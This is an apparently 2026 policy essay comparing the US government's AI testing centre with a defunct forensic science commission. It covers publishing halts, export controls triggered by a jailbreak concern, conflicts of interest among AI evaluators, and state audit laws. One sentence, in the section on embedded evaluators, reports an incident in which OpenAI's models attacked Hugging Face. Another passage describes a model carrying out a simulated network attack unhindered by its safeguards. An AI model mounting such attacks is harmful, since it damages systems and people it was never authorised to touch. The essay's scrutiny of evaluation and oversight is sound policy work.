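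The reviews have stayed relevant longer than the bodies that called for them. The Commission closed in 2017, and the council that wrote the PCAST report ended with Obama's presidency. Trump did not appoint a new council until late 2019. Yet the Justice Department was still worried enough about the report to respond to it in 2021, because defense lawyers can cite a published finding even after the body that sponsored it is gone.

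But keeping such findings current takes money and staff. PCAST asked for $4 million for NIST's evaluations, and Congress provided $1.5 million in the 2026 budget. By the end of 2024, NIST had completed three reviews, far short of an annual report on the main methods. PCAST's work has had its most visible effect in firearms cases, but judges in those cases who want an independent federal review still have to rely on the one from 2016, when only a single suitable study was available to assess.

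## Is the US government's AI evaluation centre as politically exposed as the Commission was?

PCAST's report outlasted the council because it was public. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. The centre had already lost one director that spring, and a second resigned in July.

The centre is part of NIST, like OSAC, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. Its staff test AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also write guidance on running such tests. Companies give the centre access to their models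 under voluntary agreements, and no law requires them or other agencies to act on the results.

### Three names in three years

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also set up a taskforce with experts from the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. The taskforce continued to expand under the next administration, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

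The Justice Department announced the Commission's end in 2017, less than three months after Donald Trump first took office. The AI Safety Institute survived his return in January 2025, but its mandate changed. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

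The centre got its third name because the president disliked the word "artificial". On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). This changed little at the centre. NIST kept the opening of the centre's mission statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 change mattered more, and Lutnick could make it with a press release because no statute set out the centre's duties.

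### Two directors and a publishing halt

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk, a trade publication, summarizes a different account from the Washington Post, in which the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

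His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on June 9 that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The centre could still test models and share results inside the government. The Journal linked the decision to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold some technical details, but a weaker one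 for withholding every finding.

The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, is a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Two weeks later the centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. The evaluators told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task. On average, it reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

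Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models (Khanna, 2026). In its own AI strategy, the administration had told the centre to study this.

Both July reports criticized the safeguards or security of a foreign rival's product, which suited the administration's policy. Officials weren't necessarily protecting American companies, since the most capable models were American and the security argument for silence was therefore strongest for them. But the pattern resembles the Justice Department's selective treatment of forensic advice.

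In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

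Britain's experience gives the second view some support. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It says the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Working closely with a head of government therefore need not weaken an evaluator. Such closeness is more worrying at CAISI because officials there had already stopped the centre from publishing.

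### An undisclosed testing framework

The June 2, 2026 executive order behind the halt called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

The order gave much of the new work to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote in a letter to the White House that they would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered", and that the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was already doing this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute,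 doubted that CISA was ready for it because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third.

The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

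Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or what test result would lead the government to ask for a delay. Critics of the weak bloodstain standards could at least read them and point out what was missing.

### Export controls without a published standard

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign employees working in the United States. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democratic senators described what followed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone worldwide. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. On June 26 a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls.

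The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but objected that nobody could predict when it would act again. OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after talks with officials.

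CAISI played only a small part in these decisions. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a contest between people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). She became involved after Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

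The government thus penalised Anthropic severely when there was no public standard the company could have followed to avoid the penalty. A DNA laboratory, by contrast, can read the conditions it must meet to keep its access to the FBI's database. The senators asked the administration to publish its criteria, explain the centre's role and tell companies how to appeal.

### What the centre has kept

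Transformer's article says the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", and its budget supports the first claim. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. The centre also had a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million. That request is good evidence that the administration wants the centre to continue, given that the first Trump administration tried to cut NIST's support for OSAC in 2017.

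The centre's funding is still small for its workload. The IFP estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI strategy. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The AP puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's. The two comparisons are consistent if the AP left out the loan, since both then imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million on its institute.

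This gap may affect what the evaluators find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so these lists are an imperfect measure of its work.

The centre has also taken on new work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Commerce Department later removed the details from its website without explanation. In October the company Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test's 600 questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried them on about 30 models and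 found that the models usually answered even questions they recognized as possibly dangerous.

The centre is also still drafting guidance. In November it asked for comments on a document about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

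The centre has supporters in both parties. Budd wrote to the White House in June asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible, and Khanna pressed Lutnick on the same subject in August. OpenAI has called for strengthening the centre. In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But this support has not ended the restrictions on publishing. The AP was still reporting a halt more than four months after Budd's letter.

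### The bills that would write it into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre its own statute. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It then needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

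The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to maintain the centre within NIST. The director would have a legal duty to evaluate American and foreign models, so the Secretary could no longer end that work by changing the centre's mandate. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would have given Fall a formal role in June, though the president's advisers could still have ignored him.

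The bill does less for the centre's budget. It authorizes $20 million a year, which is less than the administration requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that caps how much such a bill can authorize.

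The director would still decide whether to publish an evaluation, and would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the company. These terms might persuade companies to share more, but would also let them keep some unwelcome facts out of a report.

The law would expire five years after it took effect. That is longer than the Commission's two-year charter, but renewing the law would take another act of Congress, whereas an Attorney General could renew the charter without Congress. If the law lapsed, the Commerce Secretary could probably keep the centre running without a statute, as it runs now.

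Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the centre, have it license outside auditors, and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. But it would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Transformer reported in July that most Democrats found the override too broad. By then, the sponsors had not introduced the draft and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

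Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, to the Energy, State or Defense Department. They worry that Commerce's task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Obernolte's narrower bill allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department.

### Would a statute be enough?

Congress has sometimes tried to protect agency leaders by allowing their removal only for specific failings. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, even though the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress can therefore no longer count on such limits to keep a president from replacing an agency's leaders.

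Under Obernolte's bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director and could dismiss them at any time, so the bill would not have protected Burns.

A statute can still protect an institution whose leaders are easy to replace, as happened with the Texas commission. It can also give each new leader the same duties, as the 1994 DNA law does for FBI Directors.

The bill would protect the centre's existence and its testing in this way, but not its publications. If it required the director to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline, leaving out details that could help an attacker, the duty would also bind later directors. An official who ordered the centre to stop publishing would be breaking the law. Congress might still do nothing, but it could at least demand that the centre meet a legal duty, rather than only request publication.

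### The centre beside the Commission

| | The Commission, 2013–2017 | CAISSI in late 2026 | CAISSI under Obernolte's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two-year charter | No statute; the Commerce Secretary sets its mandate | Act of Congress, expiring after five years |
| Host | Justice Department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST |
| Budget | About $1 million a year | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | $20 million a year authorized |
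| Supporters | Research scientists, defense lawyers and some laboratory groups | OpenAI and members of Congress from both parties | Science committee voted for it unanimously |
| Freedom to publish | Published its drafts, but the department controlled its agenda | Officials have stopped some reports | Director may publish but need not |

CAISI is less likely to close than the Commission was. It has no expiry date, so an opponent would have to act openly to end it. The Commerce Department, which hosts it, also has less to lose from its findings than the Justice Department had from the Commission's, because it doesn't build AI models, although it does want American companies to sell them. No organized group has campaigned against the centre as state prosecutors did against the Commission.

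The centre is more exposed than the Commission was to political limits on what it can tell the public. The Justice Department's ban on the Commission discussing discovery lasted days, while the restrictions on the centre's reports have lasted months. Its staff also lack the job security that let Judge Rakoff protest publicly, and the former officials who spoke to the AP asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions.

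## Who would control AI evaluation standards?

CAISI's staff write guidance on testing AI models, but most people who test them work elsewhere, and some have begun writing their own rules. In forensic science, practitioners had enough seats on OSAC's early subcommittees to pass a standard without anyone else's support. AI evaluation has more kinds of practitioners, and their interests differ.

### Who does the testing

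Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams that test models before release. Outside evaluators, many of them nonprofits, test models when a developer invites or pays them. METR, one of the best known, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. University researchers also build tests, often without special access to the models.

The fourth group is government institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. It reports a criticism that their close relationship with industry, although productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's permission to test a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

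### Who writes the rules

The international standards organizations ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. In Europe, the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC run JTC 21, which drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies hold the votes on both committees, so formal voting power is divided by country. But the experts they send write the drafts, and those experts may work for AI developers, consultancies, universities or governments. Finding out whether practitioners dominate either committee would require knowing who employs the experts drafting each text.

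These committees cover much more than safety testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites two ISO/IEC standards from 2025, one on assessing an AI system's impact and one on the bodies that audit companies' management of AI. Neither gives a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote that no standards yet existed for the quality of general-purpose model evaluations.

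Smaller groups have dealt with such evaluations more directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading AI developers, published a report on how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Four months later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation and research organizations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including the research institute RAND, METR and a project at Princeton University, and none of them is an AI developer.

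The developers have written down how outsiders should assess them, and the evaluators what conditions they need. Neither group has the mix of interests that a standards developing organization is supposed to seek.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The authority's bylaws require more public governors than industry governors on its board, so an AI body with the same rule would leave developers in a minority.

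| Body | Who has the votes or seats | AI developers' share | Evaluators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Depends on the experts each country sends | Depends on the experts each country sends |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | Same | Same |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | All | None, apart from developers' own teams |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation and research organizations | None of the eight founders | All or nearly all |
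| International network of government institutes | Governments | None | All, through their institutes |

### Two groups with different interests

Crime laboratory examiners who help write a standard usually have to follow it too, so forensic reformers had little reason to distinguish control by evaluators from control by the people being evaluated. In AI, these are often separate organizations with different interests.

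A developer benefits from tests its models can pass and from reports that don't reveal its methods to competitors. An outside evaluator benefits from access to models, steady work and rules that favour the methods it already uses. A committee of evaluators might write strict rules for developers but lenient ones for checking whether the evaluators' own methods work.

Evaluators and developers disagree most about access and publication. They may both be reluctant to validate a popular test, because if a study showed that the test doesn't work, the evaluator would lose a product and the developer would lose a reassuring result. A standards body made up of both groups could look balanced and still have no members who benefit from asking whether the tests work.

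### What developers control

Developers decide which outsiders may examine an unreleased model and what they may see. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to model details and demanded results at very short notice. An evaluator with only a few days and incomplete information can miss a problem and honestly report finding none.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with privileges like those of employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

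Within weeks, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that an embedded evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would address a real risk, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

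METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing but still had to take METR's reasoning largely on trust.

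Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier METR project, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considered the assessors credible and welcomed the agreements because they were voluntary. But he thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on September 12. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen access.

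Anthropic instead announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. The partnership should increase the supply of evaluators, but a practice that starts as a developer's partner will find it harder to show that it is independent of that developer.

### A small profession

Even if developers gave up control over access and publication, the evaluators would still have much in common with them. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They quote a Center for Democracy & Technology article by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), which described "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share friends, professional contacts and ideas about which AI risks matter. Bogen and her colleagues worried that this could produce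 an ideological "monoculture".

Evaluators who all think alike can weaken an evaluation even when they are honest. If the people who design a model's tests all worry about the same few dangers, they may not think to test for others. Something similar probably happened with the seized drugs standard, when chemists who trusted their methods wrote that the results had "no uncertainty".

Much of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of AI safety research. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, which by then had twelve members. The head of one member, Guidelight,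 had worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to effective altruism. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another member. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups meant to check those companies.

These connections are good evidence that the profession is small and closely linked, but weak evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong, because a former OpenAI employee may be unusually well placed to find OpenAI's mistakes. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure and public trust rather than individuals' motives. To show capture, a critic would need to point to output such as a rule that exempts the profession's favourite tests from validation.

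METR's own finances are mixed in this respect. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing access that the companies provide. The British AI Security Institute also gives it money, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. That office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, the standard that METR and the other evaluators produced. The endorsement still has some value, but it came from a regulator that pays METR for advice.

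Another concern is which dangers to test for. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers and evaluators have concentrated on catastrophes and neglected more common harms, such as errors in software that screens job applicants. They cite a bill drafted by Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. Their criticism is reasonable, but all four work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, and broader requirements would create more work for such organizations.

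### The chemistry test

The chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, under a research agreement announced in February 2025, involves both kinds of interest. According to FedScoop, the idea grew out of the company's contacts with the centre, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale ran the test and published the results. On average, models got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds.

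Scale is paid to build tests for governments and companies. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government had to analyse the results and decide policy. He added that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" for any other subject the government cared about. If CAISI turned the test into a standard, Scale, which wrote the test, would be well placed to sell the required testing.

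Scale also has a tie to an AI developer, Meta, which bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company in 2025.

There is no sign that either interest distorted the results. The finding that models usually answered questions they recognized as possibly dangerous is awkward for developers and convenient for a company that sells safety tests, but that doesn't make it false.

Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Scale keeps the questions secret. It has good reason to, since developers could otherwise train their models on the questions and make the scores meaningless. But the secrecy also prevents an independent chemist from judging whether the questions cover the most dangerous steps in making a weapon. CAISI could ask reviewers who wouldn't profit from selling the test to examine the questions in confidence and publish their opinion. CAISI's own approval would not be enough,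 because it helped create the test.

### Why not leave developers and evaluators out?

Developers and evaluators can reply that outsiders would write bad standards because they lack access to the models and don't know how to test them. This is partly true. A model's score can change a lot with the wording of a question or the tools the model is allowed to use, and the people who trained it often know best how to bring out its full abilities. A committee of outsiders might set a test that underestimates a dangerous model's abilities. In a Virginia study cited by Kalkar and colleagues, survey participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

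Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that evaluators need inside knowledge of the companies developing them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues that evaluators also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to alarming behaviour. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on which evaluator is chosen.

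The argument shows that evaluators need access to models and that somebody on a standards committee must understand how companies build them, but not that developers or evaluators need enough votes to decide what a standard requires. A committee can ask a developer's engineers whether a test would work and what it would cost without giving them a vote.

Developers also miss things. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but Paskov and colleagues point out that the tests did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which they could do cheaply by training it further. Meta knew its model better than anyone, but it tested an easier case than the one that mattered to the public.

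Practitioners may also be more willing to follow rules they helped write. This was a strong argument for OSAC, whose standards are voluntary, and most AI evaluation is voluntary too. The argument applies more to developers than to evaluators, since developers can refuse access to anyone who insists on a standard they dislike.

### Who should sit and vote?

Seat limits are the simplest remedy, but their effect depends on how a body categorizes its members. The Academy Standards Board limits each category to a third of the seats. Under that rule, if developers and evaluators counted as separate categories, they could together hold 16 of 24 seats, enough to pass a standard over everyone else's objections.

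A stricter rule would put developers and evaluators in a single category with a limit of eight seats. Blocking a standard would take nine votes, so they could neither pass nor block one on their own. But the committee would have to find 16 other people who understood the subject, such as statisticians, security specialists from other industries, and staff of hospitals or banks that use AI.

The stricter rule would also treat an evaluator with no ties to developers as a developer. A body could instead limit this treatment to evaluators that depend on developers. METR would count as independent if dependence meant only taking developers' money. If it also included needing developers' permission to see unreleased models, METR and most other organizations that do this work would count as dependent.

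A seat on a standards body gives a member less influence if someone else has already designed the test. The international network of government institutes has run joint exercises to test AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's role in an exercise on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing but did not lead any part of the exercise or decide how to score the results. The paper recommends that every participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. This would spread influence among governments and might add tests for harms that richer countries overlook, but all the participants would still be evaluators.

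Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with some of the financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a provision of AEF-1 that keeps people from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Both rules would be fairly easy to check. Shared beliefs are harder to regulate, and Kalkar and colleagues call for more research on how to measure political or ideological conflicts.

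Independent statisticians would help check the profession's shared beliefs about methods, because they don't have to share its view of AI to notice that a test is too small. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a common test gave noticeably different results over ten runs with the same questions and format. A statistician could insist that a standard say how many runs an evaluator must do. Statisticians should probably also have the power to send a draft back, because at OSAC, outside experts objected to the "no uncertainty" claim before the vote and the board approved it anyway. But statisticians have no special knowledge of which harms deserve a test, so other people need to make that decision.

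Paskov and colleagues proposed that a vetted taskforce of independent researchers, rather than committees of interested parties, write and update EU standards for evaluating general-purpose models. The standards would aim to make results accurate within the test, informative about real use, repeatable, and easy for other organizations to check with their own equipment. A permanent taskforce could probably revise a standard faster than ASTM, which spent about two and a half years on the fiber guide.

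They suggested placing the taskforce in one of two bodies created by the AI Act. One is a scientific panel whose experts must be independent of AI providers. The other is an advisory forum where industry sits alongside academics and civil society groups, and where CEN has a permanent seat. The forum would give the taskforce a closer link to JTC 21, but the panel would protect it better from developers.

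Neither home would protect the taskforce from control by evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation nonprofit can be independent of every AI provider and still have a strong interest in which tests become standard. Three of the proposal's four authors worked at RAND, which later helped found the AI Evaluator Forum. The EU could limit how many taskforce members come from organizations that run evaluations, but the field is so small that a limit would exclude many of the people best qualified to write the standards. The taskforce could still consult them without giving them a vote.

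## What could make AI evaluation standards binding?

If an independent taskforce wrote an excellent standard for testing AI models, developers could still ignore it, just as most crime laboratories can ignore OSAC's Registry. As of early December 2026, no US law required a developer to pass a safety evaluation before releasing a model. But Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws that year on outside checks of AI, and the European Union's powers go further.

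### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, after it passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reports. It is the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use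 of its own models, but the company decides what to promise on each.

From January 1, 2028, the company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied". The auditor must have experience working with experts in model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

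Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more.

The framework is therefore enforceable, but the company has a reason to keep it vague. If the company promises to run a particular test before every release, the attorney general can penalize it for skipping that test. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" would be very hard to break. The weak standard on quality assurance for bloodstain analysis left laboratories much the same freedom.

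Another clause bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois from January 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs. This resembles a licensing rule, but the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the state can't reject it because of a bad audit. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Approving the auditors in California and Connecticut

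California regulates organizations that check AI systems but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet stated requirements. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, lets applicants propose their own tests and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security.

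The bill once included a standards body. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI auditors and review them every year. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had two seats, too few to control the commission by themselves. The others were for an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

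Before passing the bill, the California legislature removed the commission, which would have decided what verifiers check, but kept the system for approving them. The agency must instead "identify and consider" existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Technology trade associations had opposed the bill, although that doesn't prove they caused the commission's removal.

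A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, broadly those that check compliance with state law. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

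SB 813 also gives an audit some weight in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under one of the standards the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version went much further and had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise.

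Connecticut offers a benefit of this kind through a voluntary pilot. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies whose systems pass can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This could attract companies that would fight a compulsory audit, but the pilot's value to the public depends on how demanding the standards are. In *Anderson*, the court counted compliance with a permissive DNA software standard in the government's favor. If Connecticut's standards are equally permissive, a company could pass an easy check and use the result to defend itself in court against someone its system had harmed.

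### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like Illinois's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and it sets the same maximum fines. But it does not require an audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and it does not protect whistleblowers. State officials will therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them. Private citizens can't enforce either law, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

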